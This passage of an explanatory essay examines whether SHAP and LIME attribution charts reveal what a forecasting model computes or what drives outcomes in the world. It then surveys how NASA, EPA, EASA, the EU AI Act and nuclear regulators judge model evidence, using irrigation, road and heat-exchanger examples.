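Defenders of attribution can accept most of these findings and still point out that the methods work well when the model is linear or additive, the inputs are close to independent, and the reader wants a comparison with a particular baseline. Results on real data can also be less alarming than those on artificial data. When Katakam replaced the top-ranked inputs in two financial datasets with their averages and retrained the networks, the five methods' scores differed by less than 3%. The methods had apparently found inputs of similar importance, but without a random ranking for comparison, it is hard to say how good any of them was.

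For questions about a specific change, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on the changed input. If a grower wants to know what the network would forecast with 10% less snow, the engineer can lower the snow reading by 10% and run the network again. This shows exactly how the network responds and requires no baseline. Varying the reading from 80% to 120% of its current value in steps of one percentage point takes 41 runs and produces a curve, which would have been enough to distinguish models E and F.

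Direct testing requires many model runs when many inputs change together. In Bilodeau and colleagues' example, an engineer wants to know whether a model responds to changes of up to 5% in any combination of ten inputs. If the model's output can't change faster than its inputs, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect a response of more than 1% at least 90% of the time, with no false alarms. Running the model that many times is easy for a small river network but not for a slow weather model. An attribution can still help an engineer with hundreds of inputs decide which to vary first.

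A direct test shares a drawback of treating the inputs as independent. Lowering snow while leaving total precipitation unchanged describes a warmer winter, and the network may have seen few of those. The engineer should also try changing snow and total precipitation together, and tell the grower which change the answer assumes.

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting an attribution. Before relying on one, an engineer can also test it:

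- Write down the question the chart is supposed to answer. If it is about a change in one or two readings, change them and run the model.
- Add the shares to the baseline forecast. For SHAP and integrated gradients, the total should match the actual forecast, apart from small approximation errors.
- Recompute the chart with a different background sample and another sensible baseline. If some inputs are strongly correlated, try both treatments of missing inputs, or combine the correlated inputs into one bar.
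- Shift each reading by its likely measurement error and see whether the ranking holds.
- Retrain the model from several random starting points and with a few years left out. If the forecasts stay close but the charts differ, the chart describes one particular model and may not apply to its equally good rivals.
- Shuffle the recorded flows among the years, retrain, and draw the chart again. If it looks much the same, it mostly reflects this year's readings.
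- Run the software on a formula with a known answer, such as runoff model D, for which SHAP should give (10, 10) against an average year.

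## Do attributions show what drives the outcome in the world?

Suppose the irrigation engineer's chart passes all of these checks, and everyone accepts it as an exact account of what the network computes. Snow has the longest bar, so a board member proposes paying for cloud seeding, which releases particles into winter clouds to increase snowfall. The board member is assuming that more snow would put more water in the canal, but the chart shows only that the network forecasts more water when the snow reading is higher.

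The difference matters if the network relies on the snow station in the neighbouring valley. Seeding the clouds over that valley would raise the station's reading and the forecast, but the canal would get no extra water. The reading is a proxy for snow in the high valley, and it is useful only while the two rise and fall together.

### Predicting an outcome and changing it

A common cause can mislead people in a similar way. Suppose a road agency maintains 100 quiet roads and 100 busy ones, and seals cracks mainly on the busy roads because they wear faster. Heavy traffic raises a road's later roughness by 20 units, and sealing lowers it by 5.

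| | Unsealed | Sealed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet roads | 100 (80 roads) | 95 (20 roads) | −5 |
| Busy roads | 120 (20 roads) | 115 (80 roads) | −5 |
| Average of all roads | 104 | 111 | +7 |

A model whose only input is whether a road has been sealed minimizes its average squared error by forecasting a roughness of 111 for sealed roads and 104 for the rest. With an unsealed road as the baseline, sealing gets a share of +7, which is exactly how much it changes the forecast. But if the agency stopped sealing roads because of that share, each road it would otherwise have sealed would end up 5 units rougher.

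In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article in SHAP's documentation, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues simulated 10,000 customers of a subscription business and trained XGBoost to predict who would renew. SHAP showed that customers who reported more bugs were more likely to renew. Greater need for the product led customers to use it more, report more bugs and renew. In the simulation, reporting a bug had no effect on renewal, and encountering one made renewal less likely. A finance team could still use the pattern to estimate next year's revenue.

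The model also gave advertising a positive share, although advertising had no effect on renewal. The business spent more on advertising to customers who used the product heavily or had recently upgraded, so advertising spend summarised two real influences in one number. XGBoost tends to use one input that combines the information in several others. SHAP did capture the true effect of the regional economy, which was unrelated to the other influences on renewal.

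An analyst who has measured the common cause can adjust for it. The road agency could get the correct −5 by comparing sealed and unsealed roads with similar traffic. Dillon and colleagues recommend a more general method, double machine learning, in which one model predicts the input of interest from the common causes and another predicts the outcome from them. The analyst then checks whether the two models' prediction errors are correlated. In the simulation, this method correctly found no evidence that advertising affected renewal, but it can't adjust for a common cause that nobody measured.

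Adding every available measurement isn't a safe solution either. Suppose worn bearings and high speeds both make a pump vibrate more, and bearings are equally likely to be worn at every speed. A network that detects worn bearings should use both vibration and speed, because strong vibration is weaker evidence of wear in a fast pump. High speed therefore gets a negative attribution, and an operator might conclude that running the pump faster protects the bearing. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) shows that such false associations can arise with only two inputs, and that correcting them requires knowledge of how the data came about.

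*Causal SHAP* (2025) tries to get some of that knowledge from the data, using an algorithm that infers which inputs influence which. But Karimi (2026) notes in *Position* that such algorithms typically assume there are no hidden common causes. Even with unlimited data, they often can't distinguish between causal structures that would produce the same correlations.

### Testing conclusions drawn from SHAP and LIME

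Business researchers often use a model to draw conclusions about the world without having such knowledge. Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, examined 150 business papers that used SHAP or LIME. They judged that 42% used the explanations to draw conclusions about the data instead of the model, and that another 15% were ambiguous. The typical claims were that an input raises or lowers the outcome, that one input matters more than another, or that a few inputs matter most.

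Researchers tested whether attributions show what drives outcomes by simulating loan decisions for 5,000 applicants. They used a linear formula, so they knew the true effect of each input. They then trained a neural network that predicted 86% of unseen decisions correctly, and compared SHAP and LIME explanations of its predictions for 100 applicants with the formula. SHAP was no better than random numbers at identifying the direction of an input's effect or ranking the inputs. For one married applicant, SHAP gave being married the largest negative contribution, although the formula counted it in the applicant's favour. LIME did better than SHAP on every measure.

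They repeated the test on 100 simulated datasets in nearly ideal conditions, with no noise and unrelated inputs. The models predicted 82% to 99% of unseen cases correctly. But when there were more than 20 inputs, SHAP usually got the direction right less than half the time, and LIME got it right about half the time.

Most of SHAP's poor score comes from how the researchers read the shares. As with snow in a dry year, an input with a positive coefficient in a linear model gets a negative share when its reading is below average. About half of all readings are below average, so the share and the coefficient have opposite signs about half the time, even if the model is perfect. The test therefore shows that people shouldn't read the direction of an effect from a single share. An analyst who plotted one input's shares against its readings for many applicants would see the slope.

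A simple correction is to divide each share by how far the reading is from average. In the loan simulation, this raised the average correlation between SHAP's ranking and the true one from about 0 to about 0.6. Correlated inputs still caused errors. For example, married applicants were more likely to have a cosigner, and the corrected SHAP values almost never showed the right direction for the effect of marriage. Here too, the network itself may have relied on the wrong input.

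Ragodos and colleagues also tried several corrections together on real home-loan applications from a study by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston. With the corrections, the directions SHAP gave matched those in a published regression more reliably for ten of the twelve inputs. This is weaker evidence than the simulations, because the regression's coefficients may themselves be wrong. Even correct coefficients would describe how the outcome varies with an input, which is not necessarily how the outcome would change if someone changed that input.

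Many of the papers ranked inputs by their average absolute SHAP value, which depends on how much an input varied as well as on its effect. If an upstream city takes the same amount of water from the river every year, its withdrawals get a SHAP value of zero, however large they are.

### One river and several lists of important inputs

If a list of important inputs describes the river, it should be the same for every type of model. Pernat, Kasprzyk and colleagues (2025), in *The relative importance of model type and input features*, tested five types of model for forecasting the April to July water supply in each of five basins in the southwestern United States. For each combination of basin and model type, they searched a broad pool of measurements for the set of inputs that produced the best forecasts.

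The most important inputs varied with both the basin and the type of model, though the model types forecast about equally well when each used its own best set of inputs. The differences between basins may well be physical. As a hydrologist would expect, the amount of water in the snowpack on 1 April mattered most in the snowiest basins, while accumulated precipitation became more important in less snowy ones. But within a basin, every model forecasts the same river, so differences between model types there can't be physical.

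Pernat and colleagues selected inputs by forecasting skill and did not use SHAP, but their result is a problem for any method that explains one good model and treats its inputs as the river's drivers. Inputs selected across many types of model are better candidates for drivers, though frequent selection shows only that an input helps with prediction. Humidity and the Atlantic Multidecadal Oscillation, a slow variation in North Atlantic temperatures, were among the most widely selected inputs. Either might influence the rivers directly or be a proxy for something else.

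### Engineering papers that find physical processes in SHAP values

The SHAP attributions in *A Responsible Artificial Intelligence Framework for Groundwater Modeling* call into question its conclusion that both of its networks capture physical mechanisms. At one well, the Transformer's attributions gave pumping a steady negative influence and recharge a steady positive one, while the LSTM's occasionally jumped. Both networks model the same aquifer at that well, so the difference must come from the networks or from SHAP.

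Pumping lowers groundwater, but a manager needs to know by how much. Farmers probably pump more in dry years, when less rain also reaches the aquifer. The network's SHAP values for pumping could then include some of the drought's effect, and a manager who relied on them would expect too much from a pumping limit. A better test would be to run a pump at a known rate and measure the water level in nearby wells, or to compare similar wells before and after a limit that applies to only some of them.

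*Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) for scaling* (2025) treats SHAP values as the "functional roles" of variables in producing runoff. It averages the values over parts of a watershed, including the riparian zone, the strip of land along the stream. The riparian average tracked the development of hydrologic connectivity, in which wet areas link up and carry water to the stream. The paper uses this average to explain a sudden surge in streamflow.

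The match doesn't establish the explanation. SHAP values add up to the forecast's departure from its average, so their total must surge whenever the forecast does. SHAP assigns much of the increase to the riparian zone, but this only describes the model. Tracing water from the hillslopes to the stream during a storm would show whether the land behaves the same way. The paper leaves causal analysis to later work.

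In *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* (2026), the models gave substantial importance to the number of personnel, which did not affect the outcome but was correlated with size, which did. The models predicted new cases well but poorly predicted what would happen if someone changed an input. When the researchers trained the energy model only on inputs that a causal diagram linked to energy use, it could no longer rely on personnel.

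Shapley's formula can divide an outcome among causes if the analyst applies it to the results of interventions. *AutoCF* (2026) does this for three drivers of flooding. It runs a physical simulation with all eight combinations of the drivers switched on or off, then calculates each driver's share of the flood depth and of the number of buildings affected. The shares describe causes within the simulation, so how well they apply to a real flood depends on how accurately the simulation represents the place.

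### Learning about the world from an opaque model

Sullivan argues that the main obstacle to learning about the world from neural networks is link uncertainty, the lack of independent evidence connecting a model to what it represents, and not opacity, as many people think. She compares three networks that are about equally opaque.

The first network identifies melanoma from photographs of moles. Doctors already have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, so the network can help them understand why a particular mole needs a biopsy. That understanding is limited to the people the network was tested on, because most of the training images showed white skin.

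Deep Patient predicts 78 medical problems from health records. It did unexpectedly badly on uncomplicated diabetes, perhaps because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had a test does little to help predict it. This suggests that the model partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests. Sullivan concludes that it can suggest links to disease but can't yet explain why patients become ill.

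The third network guessed people's sexual orientation from dating-site photographs, scoring 91% for men and 83% for women when given five pictures of each person. Its developers presented this as support for a theory about prenatal hormones. But the network also picked up grooming and photographic conventions, which have nothing to do with those hormones, so its accuracy alone did not connect it to the theory.

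Sullivan's argument suggests treating the bars in the irrigation chart differently. Hydrologists have measured snowmelt for decades, so a large share for local snow fits a process they understand, while a large share for Atlantic temperatures would need much more support. But the independent evidence shows that snow feeds the river, not that it accounts for 20 units of this year's forecast rather than 10. That number still depends on the model and the baseline.

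Critics might add that all the understanding comes from the outside evidence rather than the model. Sullivan replies that a model can remain useful once its link to the phenomenon is secure, as the melanoma network does when it finds new visual patterns for doctors to investigate. In *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, Jensen (2026) responds to Sullivan by treating machine-learning models as phenomenological models, which describe regularities in observations without deriving them from an underlying process. Manning's equation was a model of this kind for most of its history.

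The amount of outside evidence needed also depends on how much harm a mistake could do. In her paper on inductive risk, Sullivan argues that the possibility of harm raises the standard for validating a model against the world. An engineer needs little evidence to justify inspecting a sensor, but much more to tell growers that cloud seeding will fill the canal.

### When a model can support scientific conclusions

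*Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* describes a procedure for learning about the world from a model whose individual parameters have no meaning. The researcher starts with a question about the world and checks that a perfect predictor could answer it. The researcher then chooses a method that extracts the answer from such a predictor, applies the method to the real model and data, and estimates the error.

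In the paper's example, a researcher asks how students' mathematics grades vary with their Portuguese grades, both on a scale from 0 to 20. She trains a neural network on many facts about each student, then averages its predictions for students with the same Portuguese grade. Her error estimate has to include the variation from retraining as well as from the limited sample, because equally good networks give different averages. The result is fairly certain for Portuguese grades between 8 and 17 but much less certain outside that range, where there are few students.

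This procedure finds associations. It can't show whether tutoring in Portuguese would improve a student's mathematics. The paper describes three situations in which a predictive model can help with causal questions:

- The inputs cause the outcome and have no causal connections with one another.
- The model's other inputs account for every common cause of the input of interest and the outcome, and none of them is a consequence of that input. The model must also predict well.
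- The training data include the results of interventions, and the researcher uses a method designed to find relationships that hold across them.

The road example can meet the second condition. Suppose the agency adds traffic to the model, which then forecasts every road correctly. The difference between the average forecast for the roads the agency actually sealed and the average for those it didn't is still +7, which is the correct association. If the analyst instead runs the model on all 200 roads as if they were sealed, and again as if they were unsealed, the averages are 105 and 110, and the difference of −5 is the true effect of sealing.

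The second calculation treats sealing as independent of traffic, although the two are correlated in the records. Treating inputs as independent can therefore answer a causal question when the analyst has included the right ones, while treating them conditionally describes the association. The analyst can't tell from the model or its accuracy whether the inputs are the right ones. If the agency also favours roads with poor drainage and has no drainage records, the −5 could be wrong too.

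When these conditions don't hold, an attribution can still suggest what to investigate. Ragodos and colleagues recommend this use and cite Zhang and Luo (2023), who used SHAP to find features that predicted restaurant survival and then estimated their effects with a causal method. The irrigation engineer could do something similar if dry autumn soil gets a large negative share. If the soil absorbs the meltwater, soil sensors will show it getting wetter during the melt, and the stream will rise less than the loss of snow would suggest. The engineer should test this hypothesis in a new season, because it came from the old records.

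### Is every explanation causal?

Karimi argues that explaining AI is a causal problem throughout. He sorts requests for explanation into six questions about the data, the model and particular decisions. His two theorems state that the true causal model is sufficient to answer all six accurately and completely, and that it is necessary because any incorrect causal model will get at least one wrong.

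Karimi's theorems depend heavily on how he sets up the problem. He defines an accurate and complete answer as one that matches the true causal model, so having that model is unsurprisingly sufficient. The necessity theorem assumes that any two different causal models give different answers to at least one of the six questions, which is almost the same as assuming the conclusion. He replies that the theorems set an ideal for practical methods to approach, as the best possible classifier does in prediction.

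A more serious difficulty with saying "the" causal model is that the world and the network have different ones. The theorems refer to the process that generated the data, but even a perfect causal model of the river would not show how the district's network calculates its forecast. Karimi distinguishes the two models when he explains how to classify questions. How the network responds to a lower snow reading is a causal question in a sense, but the engineer can answer it by changing the number and running the program. To find out how the river responds to less snow, the engineer needs evidence about the river.

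Karimi also accepts that explanations based on correlation may be enough for someone who only wants to detect patterns, biases or anomalies. This brings his position close to the view that an explanation should suit its purpose. His argument is most useful as a warning to anyone who plans to change the river, the road or the machine because of an attribution chart.

### Three meanings of "evidence-based"

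An engineering report that calls its model evidence-based may be making any of three claims, and each requires different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| The forecasts are accurate | Forecasts compared with outcomes that played no part in building or choosing the model, including outcomes in the conditions where people will rely on it |
| The model works as described | Tests on the model itself, such as changing its inputs, trying other baselines and retraining it |
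| An input drives the outcome | An experiment, a comparison that adjusts for common causes and states its assumptions, or measurements of the physical steps between the input and the outcome |

The road model with data only on sealing could satisfy the first two rows and still mislead anyone who used it to set a maintenance budget. Conversely, a model that includes soil moisture may forecast badly even though hydrologists have good evidence that dry soil absorbs meltwater.

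A SHAP chart belongs in the second row only after someone has tested it. For the cloud-seeding proposal, the board needs the third kind of evidence. It could seed a random selection of suitable storms, compare their snowfall with that from the unseeded storms, and check how much of any extra snow reaches the canal. The engineer can test the network's response to a higher snow reading in an afternoon, but the seeding trial would probably take several winters.

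## What engineering agencies require of a model

A cloud-seeding trial takes several winters, and an agency usually has to decide whether to rely on a model before it ends. Several agencies have written down what evidence they want before relying on one. Their documents include a law, a technical standard and a report on a workshop exercise, and most are not binding.

These documents were written for spacecraft, aircraft, reactors and pollution, not irrigation, but the district's engineer can still ask whether a SHAP chart would meet their requirements.

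### Rules for models of any kind

The most detailed general rules come from NASA. The investigation into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 helped prompt NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), which aims to reduce the risk in decisions that a model influences. It contains 43 requirements, each marked by the word "shall". They bind a project only if NASA writes them into its directives or contracts, and a designated authority can approve changes to them. NASA highly recommends the standard for models that support critical decisions and has since published a handbook to help projects comply (NASA, 2026).

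Under NASA's method, engineers weigh how serious the consequences of a decision could be and how much the model influences that decision. They also assess the model itself and, separately, the results of each use. Before 2024, a single credibility assessment covered both.

| Assessment | What engineers examine |
|---|---|
| The model | Origin of its data, verification, validation, technical review, management of its development |
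| The results of one use | Suitability of the use, origin of the inputs, uncertainty, robustness, technical review, management of the analysis |

The separation would be useful in the irrigation district. Thirty good forecasts count in favour of the network, but it may still be unsuitable in a warm, wet winter unlike any on record.

The eleven factors don't include explainability or readability. The standard also covers sensitivity analysis, which measures how results change when the inputs or assumptions change. A SHAP chart could help the engineer decide which inputs to vary, but it can't replace varying them and rerunning the network.

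The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) makes recommendations rather than requirements. Its *Guidance on the Development, Evaluation, and Application of Environmental Models* (2009) covers models that inform environmental decisions. An archived EPA glossary defines a model's "application niche" as the "conditions under which the use of a model is scientifically defensible". Peer reviewers should evaluate this niche, and stating it explicitly helps decision makers understand the model's limits.

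For the runoff network, such a statement might read: "We have tested this model on April forecasts in years when the snowpack was between 60% and 140% of average, but not after a wildfire." A grower could learn more from this statement than from the chart.

*The AQuA Book* (UK Government, 2025) is a guide for British civil servants to Analytical Quality Assurance (AQuA) in every kind of analysis. In *How we wrote the AQuA Book* (Government Actuary's Department, 2025), one of its co-authors describes its aims as high-quality analysis and "transparency around assumptions and uncertainty". An agency can be transparent in this sense about a black-box model by publishing the assumptions it made and how wrong the forecast might be.

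A SHAP chart doesn't provide that information, and it adds its own assumptions. To follow the spirit of the guide, the engineer would have to state the chart's baseline, background data and treatment of missing inputs.

### Why aviation separates users from investigators

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has written much more specific objectives for explanations. In the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning (2024), EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" about "how an AI/ML application produces its results". The information must also have a suitable level of detail and arrive at a suitable time.

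The paper's objectives depend on who needs the explanation, so they are more flexible than this definition, which alone could mean that everyone needs to know the model's mechanism.

| | Developers, certifiers and accident investigators | Pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Why they need explanations | To find errors and bias, relate outputs to inputs, and investigate accidents | To anticipate the system and judge whether its advice is appropriate |
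| What the applicant should provide | Documented explanation methods, a confidence level, monitoring of inputs and outputs, and recorded data | Clear, relevant, timely and valid explanations, and warnings of unsafe operating conditions |

The applicant, the company that wants approval for the system, should keep recordings that let an investigator reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs before an accident. An airborne system needs a memory that can survive a crash. Such recordings provide something close to what Creel calls run transparency. They don't show how a network turned the inputs into outputs, but an investigator who also has a copy of the network can rerun it on the recorded inputs and then change them one at a time.

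EASA asks applicants to monitor both the range of each input and the distribution of the inputs. This monitoring should detect when the inputs leave the conditions for which the applicant has guaranteed the system's performance. Monitoring the distribution could help catch an unusual combination of readings, such as those from a warm, wet winter.

Pilots have less time than investigators. In an emergency they may not be able to absorb a long explanation, so the system may have to give a short one or wait until afterwards. Pilots can also learn during training how a system tends to behave and later work out the reason for its actions themselves, which EASA calls "latent explainability". But the crew needs some information before the system acts. For example, a system that can lower the landing gear should inform the crew beforehand, because lowering it changes how the aircraft flies.

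How much a pilot needs explained also depends on the system's role. A system that recommends where to divert a flight needs a new kind of explanation because the pilot has to judge the recommendation, while an improved display of nearby aircraft does not. A fully autonomous system has no end user, so only developers, certifiers and investigators need explanations of it. A seasonal runoff forecast is more like the display, but if the software also recommended how much to cut each grower's allocation, it would be more like the diversion system.

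EASA does not expect every explanation to increase trust. A malfunction warning, for example, should make the pilot trust the system less. Questionnaire results showing that users trust the system more would therefore be poor evidence that an applicant had met these objectives.

### Would a SHAP chart satisfy EASA?

An attribution could be part of an acceptable explanation. EASA lists things a relevant explanation might contain, such as the steps in the system's reasoning or the weight it gave to each factor. For explaining a single output, EASA's example methods include local approximation (the approach LIME uses) and heatmaps. EASA describes these examples as illustrative, and they mainly concern networks that process images.

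The applicant would still have to show that the explanation helps its user. EASA calls an explanation relevant if the recipient can use it to assess whether a decision or action is appropriate. A chart that leads a forecaster to a frozen snow sensor could meet this test, but even a chart with correct numbers would fail it if it did not help a grower judge a forecast.

The applicant should also ensure that each explanation is valid. This objective could exclude many attribution charts. The concept paper suggests methods for several neighbouring objectives but none for this one. An applicant could use tests of faithfulness to meet it.

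Another possible measure for a substitute model like LIME's is R², the share of the variation in the black box's outputs that the substitute reproduces. *Annexe 3*, guidance from the ICO, the UK's data-protection regulator, suggests using it to measure the accuracy of the approximation. But a substitute with a high R² could still rely on different inputs from the black box, which was the problem in the COMPAS dispute.

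EASA first requires applicants to provide "learning assurance", which means planned checks that find and correct errors in the training process and show that the model performs well on new data. EASA considers explainability "impractical" without this confidence in the model's performance, so even a valid explanation can't make up for poor test results.

EASA also limits where applicants can use machine learning. For models trained on labelled examples, as most forecasting models are, it will initially reject applications in which the AI component falls into the most safety-critical classes, however well the applicant explains the model. EASA accepts that some black-box models may be impossible to understand fully, and asks applicants to reduce the remaining risk in other ways.

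Some aviation models imitate a slower physical simulation. EASA asks the applicant to record how accurate the original simulation is and to deal with the extra uncertainty from the imitation, because the imitation is "another step away from reality". If the simulation overestimates a load by 10% and a network that imitates it adds 2% to the simulation's answer, the final estimate is about 12% too high, but comparing the network with the simulation would reveal only the 2%.

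### What is in force in aviation

Issue 02 of the concept paper is the latest final version, but EASA describes it as neither definitive nor detailed guidance. EASA may still refer to it when deciding what to require of a manufacturer in a particular certification project.

The formal rules are at an earlier stage. Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025, proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (EASA, 2026). According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the consultation was to last three months and a second proposal was due in 2026. The second proposal is meant to connect the general specifications to existing aviation rules. It is not in the list of recent documents that EASA (2026) included in a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities.

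The same list includes Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper. EASA published it on 3 June 2026 and asked for comments by 12 August (EASA, 2026). It extends the guidance to other techniques, such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and to operations with no person present. The EASA download page still labels it a proposal. Like the 2025 notice, it is a draft rather than a requirement for applicants.

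Some pilots want stricter rules. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article for the aviation training industry, the European Cockpit Association calls black boxes unsuitable for aircraft, safety systems, air traffic control and maintenance if people can't understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. EASA's proposal would restrict black boxes without prohibiting them. The agency told the same publication that the proposal would initially limit how safety-critical an AI system can be and would stop safety-related systems from learning while in operation.

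Under EASA's September paper, a software tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output for safety without such a check, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. By this standard, a seasonal river forecasting model would need qualification, because nobody can fully verify its forecast until after the growers have planted.

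### Article 13 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act is the only law among these texts. Article 13 requires suppliers of high-risk AI systems to make them transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Suppliers must also provide instructions that cover matters such as the system's accuracy, known risks and arrangements for human oversight.

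Article 13 doesn't prescribe SHAP or any other method, and it doesn't require users to be able to follow the model's calculation. A well-explained attribution could help a user interpret an output, but it couldn't replace the rest of the instructions because it contains no information about accuracy or oversight.

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the water supply. A system that monitors dangerous water pressure could therefore fall under Article 13, while a forecast that only helps a district plan its allocations probably would not. Aviation follows a separate route through Article 108, which amends the EU's main aviation law. In its November 2025 notice, EASA responds to the part of the Act that contains Article 13.

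The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its obligations apply in phases, and amendments to the timetable have been proposed. When Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, revised its *Transparency guideline* (2025) in December 2025, it planned another update once the EU approved a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. At the time, a European technical standard on logging, transparency and human oversight was still under development. A supplier should check the consolidated text of the Act for the date on which Article 13 applies to its product.

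International standards don't settle the choice of method either. The ISO/IEC technical specification on explainability (2025) lists both post-hoc methods and inherently interpretable components.

### Why nuclear regulators distrust both explanations and tests

*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, 2024) contrasts AI systems that act as black boxes with the logic circuits behind a reactor's control panel. An operator can memorise those circuits and usually notices when one behaves unexpectedly. The nuclear regulators of Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States wrote the document together and state that it is neither a requirement nor guidance.

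They consider it currently infeasible to interpret transparently how an AI system's output relates to its inputs. This is a fair description of a large neural network, but it is too sweeping for a short decision tree, which also learns from data. *Characterisation of AI*, a document on the website of the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, raises the practical concern that engineers have great difficulty working out what could go wrong if they can't specify what a system should do or follow how it decides.

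The three regulators also conclude that testing alone can't provide any significant assurance that an AI system is safe. As a system becomes more complex, its possible internal states multiply faster than anyone can test them. A device with 30 on-off switches has about a billion possible states, and a computer that tests a thousand per second could test them all in 12 days. With 60 switches, the same computer would need about 37 million years. Most AI systems are far more complex than this.

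A river forecaster wouldn't need a conclusion that strong. An engineer can learn whether a network usually forecasts well without testing every possible state, but a reactor's safety systems have to work in rare emergencies. Earlier tests also may no longer apply after a model is retrained.

The regulators therefore consider the plant as well as the model, including how serious a failure would be and whether a person would have time to check the output before anyone acted on it. An AI tool that helps to design a safety system could introduce a dangerous error, but engineers can spend months checking the design. If AI controlled a protection system directly, they might have no time to check its output.

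They also advise using the simplest suitable technology, which may mean not using AI. Engineers can analyse and understand most of the ways a simple system might fail. Where AI brings a clear benefit, such as keeping workers away from radioactive material, the risk of failure may be tolerable.

### How defence in depth works

Nuclear engineers apply defence in depth by giving a plant several independent layers of protection. The layers should differ in design, because two copies of the same program can fail in the same way. Engineers also separate the layers physically and electrically, so that one fire or power failure doesn't disable them all.

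Suppose a neural network and a rule-based alarm both monitor for overheating. The network misses 10% of dangerous events and the alarm misses 5%. If the misses are independent, both systems fail in only 0.5% of dangerous events.

Now suppose both systems read the same temperature sensor, which is stuck in 2% of dangerous events. Both miss all of those events, plus 0.5% of the others. The combined rate is

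0.02 + 0.98 × 0.005 ≈ 0.025

or about one event in 40. Even a perfect network couldn't bring the rate below 2%, but a second sensor could. An explanation of the network's output wouldn't reveal the problem unless it led someone to check the sensor.

In practice, the engineer wouldn't know the network's 10% miss rate. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC point out that nobody has a method for quantifying the probability that an AI component within a system will fail. A cautious engineer can assume that the network misses every event and make the conventional layers strong enough without it, so that any warning from the network is extra protection.

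This works only if the network can't weaken the other layers. The regulators give the example of an AI system that decides which maintenance on a reactor's turbine the operator can skip. The turbine has no direct safety role, but less maintenance could cause more unplanned turbine shutdowns. Each one could force the reactor to shut down too, which puts extra demand on its safety systems. Operators can also weaken a layer if they trust the AI so much that they stop checking it.

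Another safeguard is to limit what the AI can do. If a network recommends a valve setting, a conventional controller can reject any value outside a range that engineers have shown to be safe. The engineers then need to understand the controller and the safe range, but not how the network chose its value. This does not protect against a setting inside the range that becomes dangerous when conditions change.

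### The RegLab exercise

In the first cycle of RegLab, an OECD Nuclear Energy Agency project, regulators, plant operators and technology developers tried to apply these ideas to a hypothetical system that would monitor a nuclear plant's data in real time and detect anomalies. According to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026), participants developed a use case and a mock safety case, which also covered security and environmental protection, and then examined both over two workshops.

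They concluded that explainable AI is essential for supporting a safety justification but not enough on its own for uses with high safety implications. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* adds that the systems must "show their working" in ways that people can quantify and audit. Participants also wanted data that are representative, well managed and independently verified, and tight limits to keep an application within its training conditions.

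An auditor can recompute the numbers in a SHAP chart, but this checks only the attribution. The auditor still has to find out whether the alarm was right, so the chart does not fully meet the demand for quantifiable working.

RegLab was a structured discussion of a hypothetical case, so its conclusion is expert judgement, not a measured result. It does not bind the regulators who took part. The conclusion is still more useful than a statement from either developers or regulators alone, because people who wanted to build such systems discussed the case with people who would have to approve them.

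Participants' requirements clearly depended on the stakes. They insisted on diverse and redundant barriers when they considered using AI to justify running a plant closer to its operating limits. Fixed rules or a physics model could corroborate the AI's output, or the AI could serve only as a second analysis alongside conventional methods.

### Checking a black box against physics

A heat exchanger shows how a physics model can corroborate an anomaly detector. Hot water passes its heat to cold water through a metal wall, and if little heat escapes, the hot side should lose as much heat as the cold side gains. The rate on each side is

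heat per second = mass of water per second × 4.2 × temperature change

where the mass is in kilograms, the temperature change is in degrees Celsius and the result is in kilowatts. Suppose 50 kg of hot water per second cools by 30°C, while 100 kg of cold water per second warms by 15°C. Both sides give 6,300 kilowatts.

If a faulty sensor later shows the cold water warming by only 12°C, the water appears to gain 5,040 kilowatts, which is 20% too little. An engineer who sees this imbalance knows that something needs attention, even if the network reports normal operation. If the network does raise an alarm, the imbalance supports it. The engineer doesn't need to know how the network works in either case.

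The balance doesn't identify the fault, which could be a bad sensor, a leak or a wrong flow reading. It can also miss a fault that affects both sides equally. The network and the balance may use the same readings, which would make them less independent than they look.

The irrigation district could make a similar check with a water budget. Suppose its basin covers 500 square kilometres and the snowpack holds the equivalent of 300 mm of water, or 150 million cubic metres. A very wet spring might add another 30 million. If the network forecasts runoff of 220 million cubic metres, the engineer should reject the forecast unless stored groundwater or an error in the snow measurements could account for the remaining 40 million.

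This check would catch a forecast that exceeds the water in the snowpack. A lower forecast can still be far too high when dry ground absorbs much of the meltwater, as it did in California in 2021.

### Which position each text resembles

Most of these texts combine several ideas, but each gives more weight to some kinds of evidence than to others.

| Text | Does it bind anyone? | What a SHAP chart could contribute | Closest position |
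|---|---|---|---|
| NASA standard | Yes, where a directive or contract requires it | A guide to which inputs to vary | Tested reliability |
| EPA guidance | No | Little, since it doesn't define the range of defensible use | Tested reliability |
| AQuA Book | No, it is guidance | Little, and the chart's own assumptions need stating | None of the four; it asks for openness |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Not in general, but EASA may refer to it in a project | Part of an explanation, if valid and useful | An explanation suited to its purpose, after tests of performance |
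| AI Act, Article 13 | Yes, for high-risk systems once it applies | Help with interpreting an output | An explanation suited to its purpose |
| Nuclear regulators' paper | No | Little | Reliability of the whole plant instead of the model |
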